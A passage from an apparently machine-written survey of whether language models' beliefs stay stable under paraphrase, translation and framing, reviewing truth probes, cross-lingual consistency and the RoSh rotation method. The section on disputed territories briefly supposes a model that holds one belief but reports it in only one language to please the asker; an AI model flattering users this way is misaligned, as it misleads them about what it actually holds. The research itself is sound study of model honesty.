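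Some of the changes to the text do more than reword it. Negation reverses the truth value, so it belongs in a test of equivariance, not in T. A single typo can change the proposition by turning "Iran" into "Iraq", and people may also be unable to read a heavily garbled sentence. None of the changes is an ordinary English paraphrase, because Haller and colleagues found it hard to generate reliable ones automatically. Translation lowered AUROC without noticeably raising perplexity, so unfamiliar text can't fully explain the drop in AUROC.

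### A new probe for every version

Haller and colleagues trained a new probe for each changed version of a dataset. They therefore tested whether some probe could separate true from false statements with typos, and not whether the probe for clean text still worked. Three requirements are easy to confuse here, and each is stricter than the one before:

1. Separability: in every form of the text, some direction separates true statements from false ones.
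2. A shared direction: the same direction does so in every form.
3. Equal scores: a statement gets the same score in every form.

The invariance criterion requires equal scores across wordings. If no direction separates true from false in garbled text, no shared direction can do so either. The losses that Haller and colleagues found therefore count against all three requirements (separability, a shared direction and equal scores), at least for the layer and the kinds of probe they used. But when a retrained probe succeeds, that shows only that some direction separates true from false in the text it was retrained on.

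In their tests on Llama 3.1 8B, negating the simple statements did not hurt the retrained probes, whereas the fixed probes that Levinstein and Herrmann tested had failed on negated sentences. The information was available in both affirmative and negated sentences, but the direction learned from one form didn't work for the other.

Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) also fitted separate probes in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, but they kept the statement the same and reworded the question about it. They asked models to classify statements using one of three word pairs: "True" and "False", "Valid" and "Invalid", or "Yes" and "No". For each pair, they trained a linear probe to predict the model's answer from the activation for the statement alone. The probes did equally well with all three pairs in Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma 2 2B, their performance varied with the words, most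 of all in the early layers. These results again concern separability, because each wording had its own probe.

### One probe for four styles of medical writing

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) tested whether the same direction separates right from wrong answers across writing styles. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of American medical exam questions, and paired each with a right and a wrong answer. They then used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rewrite every pair in four styles: a textbook, a patient's question, a doctor's clipped notes and casual internet writing. They trained linear probes on only the textbook versions, in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and tested the probes on the other styles without retraining.

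The probes' average AUROC was 0.775 on textbook language and 0.095 lower on the other three styles. Guessing would score 0.5, so the probes lost about a third of their advantage over guessing, and more than half of it on the doctors' notes. Mishra and colleagues still call the truth direction "largely robust" to style, and the change in style was large, since the notes and the casual versions had six to seven times the perplexity of the original questions.

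AUROC fell by about 0.03 when the medical specialty changed. It fell more when the dataset changed, by 0.12 on medical questions from MMLU and by 0.21 on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical exam questions. To test whether the format of the MedMCQA questions caused the drop, the team rewrote 100 of them in the style of MedQA without changing the answers. AUROC barely changed, from 0.561 to 0.559. By elimination, the team suspects that the difference lies in how the exam writers wrote the wrong answers.

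Another possible cause is length. When Claude rewrote the questions, it tended to make the correct answers longer than the wrong ones. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten styles, but 0.52 on the original MedMCQA questions. Probes trained and tested on the original MedQA answers, where length barely predicts correctness, averaged 0.653, so they were detecting something other than length. But a length cue shared by all four styles may have made the probes look more stable than they were, and losing that cue could explain part of the drop on MedMCQA.

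The evidence on negation comes from reading individual errors, not from a separate test. Mishra and colleagues examined the most confident mistakes of the probe for Llama 3 8B. In seven of the 32 they counted, the probe had rejected a correct statement that contained a negation. For example, it scored a correct answer 0.000 when the answer said that the drug bromocriptine was probably not the cause of a patient's symptoms.

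Rewording changed the scores even where it preserved the ranking of statements. For Llama 3 8B, the best cut-off between "true" and "false" was 0.64 for textbook language, 0.97 for patients' questions, 1.00 for doctors' notes and 0.04 for casual writing. So if a probe's score is the credence b(x), a change of style can change b substantially. A tester could correct for this with a separate cut-off for each style, but the result would then depend on the tester's knowledge of the style, and the raw score would still fail the criterion.

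### Stock phrases and word patterns

Rewording barely lowered a probe's score in a gentler test. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe in Alibaba's Qwen2-7B on answers to TruthfulQA questions. They tested it on new questions, with the answers in their original form and in four reworded versions. The AUROC was 0.926, compared with 0.94 for the same model on new questions without rewording. The paper reports a larger drop of 7.2% because it compares 0.926 with 0.998, the probe's score on its own training examples.

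Cho and colleagues made their paraphrases by putting a stock phrase before the answer: "The answer is:", "To be precise,", "In other words," or "Simply put,". The answer itself stayed the same, and the probe reads the activation at its last token. The result shows that the probe's output is stable when an opening phrase is added, which is much weaker than stability under new vocabulary or a new sentence structure.

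A probe's accuracy after a change of text is also poor evidence of an internal truth signal if the probe relies on a surface pattern that survives the change. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measures this risk with a baseline that uses no language model, a simple classifier trained to predict which statements are true from short sequences of letters and words alone. It did little better than chance on most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets. But it was right 99% of the time on statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than fifty-four", because a large first number makes such a statement likely to be true.

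Garg then trained the classifier on some datasets, tested it on others, and compared its accuracy with the accuracy Marks and Tegmark had published for their probes in two sizes of Llama 2.

| Trained on | Tested on | Word patterns alone | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Negated Spanish–English translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
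| Cities, plain only | Cities, negated | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" only | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

On the translation statements, word patterns learned from number comparisons were useless, but the probes were right 97% of the time. Garg expresses this as the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that a probe achieves:

(0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94.

This is good evidence that the probes in these two experiments picked up more than wording. But the last two rows, which are just as important, show that a probe trained only on "larger than" did very badly on "smaller than" in the smaller model and was close to guessing in the larger one. Both successful probes had trained on pairs of datasets that use almost the same words with opposite truth values, which stops a probe from relying on those words. This agrees with Bürger and colleagues' account of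 negation.

All four tests change the facts or their truth values as well as the wording. They show that a direction can generalise, but not that a given statement keeps its score when its wording changes.

### Models trained to give wrong answers

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports what at first looks like the worst failure under paraphrase. Zolfaghari made two copies of each of five models, then trained one further on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. Linear probes separated the two copies' activations with an AUROC of at least 0.9997. On paraphrased questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, whether the paraphrase replaced words with synonyms, changed the sentence structure, or translated the question into another language and back.

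Unlike the other probes, these learned to tell which copy an activation came from, not whether one model treated a statement as true. Extra training leaves traces unrelated to truth. When Zolfaghari trained two more copies on random material, a probe could tell those apart almost perfectly too. The direction separating them was nearly perpendicular to the one separating the "honest" and "dishonest" copies, which Zolfaghari takes as some evidence that the two signals are distinct. That evidence is weak, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

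The same probes also scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on MMLU questions, which differ from the training questions in both wording and subject. If new wording alone destroyed the signal, the probes should have failed on MMLU too. Something else about the paraphrase test may have caused the collapse, so the test is weak evidence about whether ordinary truth directions survive rewording.

### An unstable state or a poor instrument?

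In a paper for the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Mendozza and Søgaard tested all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for a belief. They found only moderate coherence, a condition that includes stability under rewording. This weakens the case for calling a representation a belief but doesn't rule it out. The result also doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from rewording and how much from errors in logic. A probe's score alone can't distinguish an unstable state in the model from a poor measurement of that state.

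Retraining a probe on the texts where it failed can show whether the activations still contain information about truth. Cho and colleagues applied probes trained on TruthfulQA to HaluEval, a dataset about false statements in generated text, and got an AUROC of 0.18 to 0.47, which is worse than guessing. When they retrained on HaluEval, the score rose to 0.99. The directions used by the old and new probes were about 85 degrees apart. The activations did contain information that separated right answers from wrong ones, but the old probe detected it poorly.

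But a retrained probe may succeed by learning a surface pattern of the new dataset, as Garg's classifier did with numbers. Even if it does detect truth, the model could have unrelated signals for exam answers and everyday statements. A better remedy is to train one probe on several datasets and test it on another. For the five models in this experiment with at least a billion parameters, this raised the average AUROC on new datasets from 0.39–0.66 to 0.73–0.91. That suggests the datasets partly share a signal, which training on a single dataset had mixed up with features of that dataset.

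A comparison with the model's own verdicts can also show that a probe is poor. Haller and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B, P(True) was more robust than both kinds of probe on all four datasets. On MMLU its slope was −0.92, compared with −3.35 for the linear probe and −5.30 for the neural network. These slopes are comparable because all three come from the same model and so share a perplexity scale. The model could apparently still judge many of the altered statements that the probes could no longer classify. The probes may have done worse partly because Haller and colleagues chose the best layer for each one on the original text and kept it for the altered versions, where another layer might have worked better. In the 8-billion-parameter model, P(True) was no more robust than the probes, so that model's grasp of the altered text probably did get worse.

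A probe's score can also fall because the text contains less information. Garg shows this with small models that learned to combine the results of simulated studies, where one can calculate the best score any probe could reach. On a new kind of data, the share of variation the probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best possible share fell from 0.82 to 0.47, so the probe did no worse relative to what was possible. Researchers could estimate the best possible score for garbled sentences by asking well-informed people to judge the same texts.

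Editing activations would test more directly for a shared state. Cho and colleagues pushed Qwen2-7B's activations along the probe's direction while it answered TruthfulQA questions. The share of wrong answers was 61% with a strong push towards "incorrect" and 52% with an equally strong push towards "correct", while pushes in random directions had almost no effect. However, they found and tested the direction on questions from the same dataset, without rewording any of them. If a direction found with one wording also shifted answers to paraphrases the same way and answers to negated questions the opposite way, this would be much stronger evidence of a single state than a high AUROC, because it would show that the model uses the same signal whatever the wording.

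## Does a model believe the same thing in every language?

Translation is the most demanding rewording test because it can change every word, the word order and even the alphabet. A model that gives the same answer in English and Arabic is probably not reacting to a pattern in the words. The test is less demanding between languages that share an alphabet. In Portuguese, "Colorado shares border with Wyoming" becomes "Colorado compartilha fronteira com Wyoming", which leaves the two names unchanged, and they carry most of the information.

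An answer that changes between languages is harder to interpret. Pierre answered as he did because he didn't know that two names stood for one city. This seldom explains a language model's answers, since a model can usually translate the names when asked. The model may instead lack the information in one language, fail to retrieve it, interpret the question differently, or hold the information in a form that its read-out handles badly.

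### How often do the answers agree?

Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, compared answers to the same factual questions in 13 languages. Direct answers in the language of the question agreed between two languages only 49.8% of the time. Accuracy was 66.5% in English but 37.3% in Chinese, and a gap like this alone produces disagreement, since a right answer and a wrong one can't match.

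To separate consistency from accuracy, they sort each pair of answers into one of three groups: both right, one right, or both wrong. They then calculate how much agreement a new method would produce if it changed only the sizes of the groups:

expected agreement = the sum over groups s of P_old(agree | s) × P_new(s).

Suppose that with an old method, both answers are right in 40% of pairs, and these always agree. Only one answer is right in another 30%, and these never agree. Both are wrong in the remaining 30%, and these agree three times in ten. Total agreement is 49%. If a new method raises the first group to 60% and shrinks the other two to 20% each, we should expect agreement of 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 66%. Greater accuracy can't explain agreement above 66%.

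In their most consistent method, the model works through each question in all 13 languages and then combines the results. Agreement rose about 24 points, to 74.1%. Greater accuracy alone was expected to raise it about 18 points, to 68.1%. Two right answers nearly always agree, and a right answer almost never agrees with a wrong one, so most of the other 6 points must come from wrong answers that match. A mistake that a model repeats in several languages is better evidence of a false belief than a different guess in each.

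However, this method draws on the same 13 languages whatever the language of the question, so the final answers should agree more simply because they come from similar pools. Some of the disagreement in the 49.8% figure is also due to chance, because the models sampled their words at random and the comparison doesn't subtract the disagreement between repeated answers in one language.

Other results suggest that models often have learned a fact but can't retrieve it in the language of the question. One question, in Italian, was where the Argentine lawyer Rubén Saúl Stiglitz got a law degree. When instructed to work in English, the model answered the University of Buenos Aires. When it could choose a language, it picked Spanish and gave the right answer, the National University of La Plata.

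Diskind and colleagues also tested facts that have a Wikipedia article in only one of the languages studied. The model was right 38.4% of the time when it answered directly, 44.6% when it reasoned in the language of the question, and 53.1% when it first considered where the fact came from and then chose a language to suit. The model is like Jack, who can say where Beatrice Ogden lives but can't name the person in 23-H. An access table for a model would include the language of the question as part of the situation.

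Two different answers can also both be right. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, sampled answers from four models in six languages and measured how far apart the answer distributions were, with 0 meaning identical. The average distance was 0.13 for capitals and 0.41 for people's occupations. A model that called Albert Schweitzer a doctor in English and a theologian in German would be right both times. Manev took only ten samples at each of two randomness settings, so some of the distance is noise. Even if a model chose each of two answers half the time in both languages, two sets of 20 samples would typically be about 0.1 apart.

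### Smaller languages

Models tend to do worse in languages with less training text. In *Truth Knows No Language*, Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025) had professionals translate the TruthfulQA questions about common misconceptions into four languages. An AI judge rated the answers of six models trained to follow instructions as truthful 76.5% of the time in English, 72.2% in Spanish and 55.1% in Basque. The best model, Gemma 2 27B, had a smaller drop, from 84.0% in English to 73.1% in Basque.

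Models without such training looked more truthful in Spanish than in English because they more often gave Spanish answers like "I have no comment", which TruthfulQA counts as truthful. Human graders rated 36% of the answers from one of these models, Llama 3 70B, as truthful in English and 58% in Spanish, but they rated 98% as informative in English and 67% in Spanish.

Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, avoided free-form answers. They compared the probability a model assigned to a claim after a description of factual statements with the probability it assigned after a description of false ones. The score based on this comparison had an AUROC of 0.778 in English, 0.581 in Hindi and 0.601 in Thai. But the scores were better calibrated as probabilities in Hindi than in English, meaning claims scored at, say, 0.6 were true closer to 60% of the time. A score can be well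 calibrated and still be almost no help in separating true claims from false ones. If half of the claims are true, a constant score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but is the same for every claim.

### Political questionnaires

Models' political beliefs seem to change with the language. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire that places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each from −10 to 10. Each model answered every statement four times in English, Spanish and French.

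GPT-3.5 scored 2.1 points further to the economic right on the official Spanish questionnaire than on the English one. To test whether the official translation was responsible, the team machine-translated the English version into Spanish and French. They also reworded the questionnaires in all three languages by translating them into German and back. The table shows the economic score in Spanish minus the score in English, so a positive number means further right in Spanish.

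| Model | Official versions | New translation | Reworded versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.13 | +2.66 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.63 | −1.91 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.09 | +0.25 | −1.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.00 | +0.59 | −1.47 |
| Mistral Large | −1.72 | −1.19 | −1.56 |

GPT-3.5's shift remained with the new translation but disappeared when the team reworded both questionnaires, while three models that had shown almost no difference moved to the left in Spanish. Rewording the English questionnaire by itself moved four of the five models 0.9 to 2.5 points to the right, about as far as any switch to Spanish moved them. Much of the apparent effect of Spanish may therefore come from the wording of the English questionnaire it is compared with.

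Some differences were more consistent across versions of the test. GPT-3.5 scored further right in French than in English by 4.8 points with the official versions, 5.6 with the new translation and 2.6 with the reworded ones. GPT-5.2 scored further left in French in all three, by 1.7, 1.6 and 3.1 points. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also tried a different political test, in which GPT-3.5 did not move to the right in Spanish. They conclude that such scores describe a particular combination of model, language and questionnaire, not that a model literally holds different political beliefs in each language.

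Weeber and colleagues found very few differences across five Western European languages, but they kept only the six of fifteen models that passed their robustness checks. If those checks removed the models most sensitive to wording, the result fits the idea that unstable answers can be mistaken for an effect of language.

Even a reliable shift in the economic score would be weak evidence about any single belief. The score adds up answers to 18 statements, so it can stay the same while several answers change in opposite directions. Many of the statements are also about what a government should do, so the answers depend on values as well as beliefs, as choices in the disease problem do.

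### Who governs Ceuta?

Questions about territorial disputes are closer to plain questions of fact. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) introduced BorderLines, a set of 726 multiple-choice questions about 251 disputed territories. The questions about each territory are in English and in the languages of the countries that claim it. When asked about Ceuta, a city on the African coast that Spain governs and Morocco claims, a model answered "Spain" in Spanish and English and "Morocco" in Arabic.

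In Li and colleagues' published comparison, the most consistent of the early models, a version of GPT-3, gave matching answers for 63.1% of language pairs, compared with 43.5% for random choice. They scored these models by comparing the probabilities of the countries' names as continuations of the question. This may have exaggerated the differences between languages, because a country's name may be especially common in its own language, which would raise its probability there whatever the model had learned about the territory.

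Later work suggests that a model's answers depend partly on which considerations it takes into account. *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025) gave GPT-4o documents about each dispute and had it weigh their arguments before answering. This raised its agreement with the country in control by 15 to 20% compared with only reading the documents, both in English alone and across all the languages together.

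*Same question, different history* (2026) asks who deserves credit for 21 inventions and discoveries claimed by people from different countries. As a control, it adds magnetic resonance imaging, which has several claimants but no dispute between nations. If answers about imaging changed with the language as much as the others did, national disputes would be a poor explanation for the changes.

### The language of a question as evidence

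The language of a question gives a model information about who is probably asking, and sometimes this should change the answer. *Location Not Found* (2026) collects questions whose answers depend on where the asker lives. Its translators had to use the general Hebrew word for "parliament" instead of "Knesset", which would have picked out the Israeli parliament. A question about "the parliament" then probably concerns Israel if it is in Hebrew and some other country if it is in Portuguese. The two versions are about different propositions, so different answers don't violate invariance.

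Ceuta's status, by contrast, doesn't depend on who is asking. Li and colleagues point out that people can accept different wedding customs in different cultures, but not two rival claims to the same land. Still, "Is Ceuta a territory of Spain or Morocco?" could be about who governs the city or who has the better right to it, and a model may interpret the question differently in different languages. "Which country governs Ceuta today?" would be a less ambiguous test.

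Even when the question is clear, its language may suggest which answer the asker would like to hear. A model that adapts its answer to please the asker could have the same belief in Spanish and Arabic but report it in only one of them. Testers could check for this by stating in every version that the asker lives in the same place, such as Canada. If the two answers then agreed, the model had probably been using the language as a clue about the asker. If they still differed, the model might be retrieving different information in each language.

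Manev's experiments show that a clue about nationality can have such an effect without any change of language. When Gemma 3 12B was told in English to answer from the point of view of someone from the relevant country, its answers moved towards those it gave in German, Spanish or Bulgarian in eight of nine comparisons. The model could therefore give answers like these in English but didn't by default. This doesn't prove that a question in Bulgarian works like an instruction to answer as a Bulgarian, since different causes could produce similar answers.

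*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that models give more pro-China answers to questions about relations between China and the United States when asked in Chinese than in English. It suggests that multilingual models may contain several inconsistent worldviews. A model could also have one worldview and express it differently to different people. Answers alone can't distinguish these possibilities, which is a reason to look at activations.

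### Do languages share an internal representation?

In 2024, Chris Wendler and colleagues had Llama 2 translate words such as the French "fleur" into Chinese. They applied the model's read-out to its middle layers to see which word it would produce if it stopped there. The English word "flower" became likely in those layers, and the Chinese word became more likely only later. This could mean that the model worked in English, or that it worked with concepts that happened to lie close to English words.

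Clément Dumas and colleagues tested the second idea the same year by copying activations from one translation task into another. They could change either the concept a model expressed or its output language without changing the other, so the two seem to be at least partly separate.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic traced the steps inside its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers broke activations down into features, patterns that tend to appear with a recognisable concept. Willison (2025) noted in *27th March 2025* that the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages.

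One of the prompts asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym for "small" instead of a word for "large", in whichever language the prompt used. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", it gave a word for "cold". Replacing the features for the language changed the language of the reply. These edits show that the model used the shared features to produce its answers.

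Studies of other models have found similar results. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that editing a small set of features in the last layers is enough to change the output language. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* studies models that slip into another language mid-reply, and finds separate processes for maintaining the language and representing the meaning.

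Agreement between languages may be lost in a model's last layers. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, took English sentences such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced only the name with its equivalent in another language, which directly tests a swap of names that refer to the same thing. For languages unlike English, such as Arabic and Tamil, agreement with the all-English sentence fell steadily through the layers of a small Llama model. In a larger one, agreement recovered from the middle layers on but hit a bottleneck at the last layer.

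Even if a model represents "large" or "Paris" the same way across languages, it may not hold the same beliefs in each, since it can represent a claim without treating it as true.

### A signal that the read-out misses

*Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) looked for a shared signal of truth using 1,500 claims, half true and half false, in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. Eight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters judged each claim, and the team scored the claim by how much more the model favoured "TRUE" than "FALSE" as its next word.

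Every model did better in English than in the other languages on average, though the gap was tiny for some of the larger models. The worst case was Meta's Llama 3.2 3B in Arabic, where its verdicts had an AUROC of 0.523, close to guessing, compared with 0.857 in English. Yet a linear probe trained on its activations for the Arabic claims reached 0.871. The verdicts therefore reflected little of the information in the activations that separated true claims from false ones.

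The team's explanation is that activations for Arabic and English are arranged similarly but differ in position and orientation. They therefore shift the Arabic activations to where the English ones lie and rotate them to match, a method they call RoSh, for rotation and shift.

### A worked example in three dimensions

Ahmad and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model whose activations have three numbers. The read-out uses only the first, where a high value means "true" and a low value means "false".

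| Claim | English | Arabic | Arabic minus its average | After rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First true claim | (2, 1, 0) | (4, 7, 0) | (−1, 2, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| Second true claim | (2, −1, 0) | (6, 7, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | (2, −1, 0) |
| First false claim | (−2, 1, 0) | (4, 3, 0) | (−1, −2, 0) | (−2, 1, 0) |
| Second false claim | (−2, −1, 0) | (6, 3, 0) | (1, −2, 0) | (−2, −1, 0) |

In English, the read-out gives 2 to both true claims and −2 to both false ones. In Arabic, it gives 4 and 6 to the true claims and the same values to the false ones, so it doesn't separate them. The second number is 7 for true claims and 3 for false ones, which separates them perfectly, but the read-out doesn't use it.

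We can fix this by first subtracting the average Arabic activation, (5, 5, 0). The first numbers are then −1 and 1 for both true and false claims, so the shift alone doesn't help. We then rotate by a quarter turn, which changes (x, y, z) into (y, −x, z), and add the English average, which is (0, 0, 0) here. Every Arabic claim now has the same activation as its English counterpart, so the read-out works again.

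In a real model, the correction has the same form:

h → (h − μ_Arabic)R + μ_English,

where h is an activation, each μ is an average and R is a rotation (the method also allows mirror images). To find R, the team took 750 of the claims and lined up each one's Arabic activation with its English activation. Let A and B be the tables of these activations after subtracting the averages. The best R makes AR as close as possible to B while preserving all distances. A standard calculation gives it: factor AᵀB into UΣVᵀ, its singular value decomposition, and set R = UVᵀ.

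This step requires pairs of translations but not knowing which claims are true. The team did use that knowledge to choose up to three layers to correct in each language, then tested the corrected models on the other 750 claims.

### What the correction recovered

The table gives the AUROC of the verdicts in English and the average for the other seven languages, before and after the correction.

| Model | English | Other languages, before | Other languages, after |
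|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.857 | 0.740 | 0.829 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.834 | 0.704 | 0.809 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.860 | 0.833 | 0.844 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.885 | 0.879 | 0.889 |
| Llama 70B | 0.879 | 0.865 | 0.883 |
| Average of all eight | 0.870 | 0.823 | 0.859 |

The correction closed 75% of the gap on average, and Llama 3B's AUROC in Arabic rose from 0.523 to 0.841. It helped little for DeepSeek 67B in Arabic, where AUROC rose only from 0.642 to 0.658. Across all models and languages, models still misjudged in another language 12.3% of the claims they judged correctly in English, down from 15.7%.

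A rotation and a shift can't add information about which claims are true, so the improvement must come from information already in the activations. Pairing the translations correctly also mattered. Across the seven other languages alone, the average AUROC was 0.820 without the correction and 0.853 with it. Matching each claim with a random English claim before calculating the rotation reduced the average to 0.621, and a random rotation gave 0.658.

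Ahmad and colleagues trained a separate probe for each language and compared the probes with the verdicts to find out how much of the original gap came from the read-out. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.935 in English and 0.910 in the other languages, a difference of about 0.026 before rounding. That part of the gap reflects information that a linear probe couldn't find in the other languages. The verdicts scored 0.066 below the probes in English and 0.086 below them in the other languages, so the poorer read-out accounts for about 0.021 of the gap, slightly less than half.

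The correction recovered more than that 0.021, because the read-out fails to use some of the information in English too. After the correction, verdicts in the other languages fell only 0.051 short of the probes. This comparison somewhat favours the other languages, since the team chose the best layers to correct for each of them but not for English.

The test itself may have caused part of the problem. The instructions were in the language of the claim, but the model always had to reply with the English word "TRUE" or "FALSE", so a model that would have answered well in Arabic could do badly. The translations also inserted names into fixed templates, which produced ungrammatical sentences in Polish. The paper describes the claims as a mixture of fact-checked news and encyclopedic facts, but its list of templates contains only simple relations, such as "S and O are twin cities". A signal that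 measures only how often two names occur together could separate many of the true claims from the false ones.

The team also found that the tokenizer for DeepSeek 67B had been deleting all Chinese, Arabic and Russian characters, so the model received blank claims. Fixing this raised the AUROC in Chinese from 0.501 to 0.855. The uncorrected result would have suggested that the model had no beliefs in Chinese.

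The worked example also makes the cause look clearer than it is. In an earlier version of the study, Ahmad and colleagues reported that the truth direction outside English lay almost at right angles to the direction the read-out uses. But the measured angle is about 90 degrees in English too, so it can't explain why the read-out does worse in other languages. The researchers don't know why other languages have a different position and orientation.

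### One decoder or many?

If the explanation is roughly right, the model's state is equivariant under translation and not invariant. Translating a claim into Arabic changes the activation, but by approximately the same rotation and shift for every claim. Whether the model then passes the invariance test depends on the decoder, which is whatever turns an activation into a credence. Let d be a decoder and h(x) the activation for a text x. With one decoder for all languages, the criterion is

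d(h(t(x))) = d(h(x)) for every translation t.

Llama 3B fails this badly if d is the model's own read-out. With a separate decoder dₜ for each language, the criterion becomes

dₜ(h(t(x))) = d(h(x)),

and the model comes much closer to passing, because dₜ can undo the rotation before it reads the result.

This choice matters in the worked example, where the two languages share a truth direction but a claim gets a different score in each. A probe that adds the first two numbers gives 3 and 1 to the true claims in English, and −1 and −3 to the false ones. In Arabic it gives 11 and 13 to the true claims, and 7 and 9 to the false ones. The probe ranks true claims above false ones in both languages, but false claims in Arabic score higher than true claims in English, so no single cut-off works for both. No other linear probe can separate true from false in both languages with one cut-off either.

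Separate decoders can instead make the criterion too easy to meet. In 3,072 dimensions, a linear probe can usually fit even random labels for 750 claims, so testers must check it on new claims. A more powerful decoder could pass even that check by reconstructing the Arabic sentence from the activation and looking the claim up in an encyclopedia. Its scores would be the same in every language, but the knowledge would be in the decoder, not the model.

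How much freedom a decoder has, and where that freedom comes from, matters more than the number of decoders. A program that detects the language and then applies the right one of eight probes is technically a single decoder. A rotation in 3,072 dimensions has about 4.7 million adjustable numbers, compared with 3,073 in a linear probe. The evidence from RoSh is still persuasive because the rotation was calculated from pairs of translations, without truth labels, and it worked on claims not used to calculate it.

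Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition gives a reason to prefer a single decoder for all languages. It requires the same way of reading a representation to work across subjects, and it extends naturally to languages. Suppose that true claims lie at +1 along some direction in English and at −1 in Arabic. A separate probe for each language would be perfectly accurate, but the Arabic probe would have to reverse the direction, which counts as a different decoding scheme. Herrmann and Levinstein also want a representation to be useful to interpreters, and each extra decoding scheme makes it less useful. They treat their conditions as matters of degree, so a model that needs a simple correction for each language would satisfy uniformity less well but wouldn't fail it outright.

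The model's later layers are a better guide to its beliefs than any decoder a researcher could build, because they determine what the model does. By that standard, Llama 3B had information about the Arabic claims that it couldn't use to reach a verdict. This is less than an ordinary belief, since the model's answers in Arabic showed almost no sign of the information. But after the team rotated the activations, the same later layers gave much better verdicts, which suggests that the information was already in nearly the right form for the model to use.

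A separate decoder can also hide a real disagreement. Suppose a model accepted in Arabic exactly the claims it rejected in English, and acted accordingly in each language. RoSh would pair each Arabic claim with its English counterpart and find a transformation that aligned them, which would hide the conflict. To detect it, testers would have to check how the model behaves in Arabic, such as which claims it relies on when it answers other questions.

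An isolated disagreement is harder to miss with RoSh, because it applies the same transformation to every claim. Researchers could therefore test a contested claim by calculating the transformation from undisputed claims, such as which country Lyon is in, and applying it to the Arabic claim that Ceuta belongs to Spain. If the result landed among the true claims, as the English version did, a model that still answered "Morocco" in Arabic would probably have the same internal state in both languages but report it differently. If the result landed among the false claims, the model would be treating the claim itself differently in Arabic.

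## Can one degree of belief explain a model's choices across framings?

A question about Ceuta should get the same answer in Arabic as in Spanish. Other changes to a question should change the answer even when the belief stays the same. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of rain can sensibly say "no" to "Do you think it will rain?" and "yes" to "Are you taking an umbrella?"

So matching answers are the wrong thing to look for when one prompt asks for a forecast, another offers a bet and another asks for a decision. A better version of the criterion requires all the answers to depend on a single number. Write z(x) for a model's degree of belief about case x, and Fₖ for the rule that turns this number into an answer under framing k. Then

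answer under framing k = Fₖ(z(x)),

with the same z in every framing. Paraphrases are the special case in which Fₖ is also the same for every wording, so the answers should match, apart from chance.

Smolin and Wilder tested this idea on nine models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They treat z as a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly and that researchers infer from its effects on several outputs. Each model judged 500 cases in each of three domains:

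- **Medicine.** The model read a patient's profile from an American health survey. The unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.
- **A social game.** The model read part of a game of Werewolf, in which some players secretly belong to the werewolf team and the others try to find them. The unknown was whether a particular player was a werewolf.
- **Science.** The model read the materials for a survey experiment. The unknown was whether the average response was higher in condition A than in condition B.

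Every case came with 16 prompts, each repeating the full case. One asked for a numerical probability, and two asked the model to choose from five levels of likelihood or five ranges of probability. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

### A bet, a cost and a threshold

Twelve of the 13 decisions came in matched sets of three. In one set, the prompts for the kidney patients worked as follows.

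1. A bet wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not. For someone with credence z, the expected gain is 2z − (1 − z) = 3z − 1, which is positive when z is above 1/3.
2. Failing to screen a sick patient costs twice as much as screening a healthy one. The expected cost is 2z without screening and 1 − z with it, so screening is better when 2z > 1 − z, which again means that z is above 1/3.
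3. The prompt tells the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%.

An agent that maximises expected value should therefore give the same answer to all three. If the bet wins r points and a missed case is r times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(r + 1). The table shows the four sets, with the right action for someone who thinks the patient has a 25% chance of being ill.

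| Bet wins | Missed case costs | Stated threshold | At 25%, accept or screen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2 false alarms | 33.3% | No |
| 4 points | 4 false alarms | 20% | Yes |
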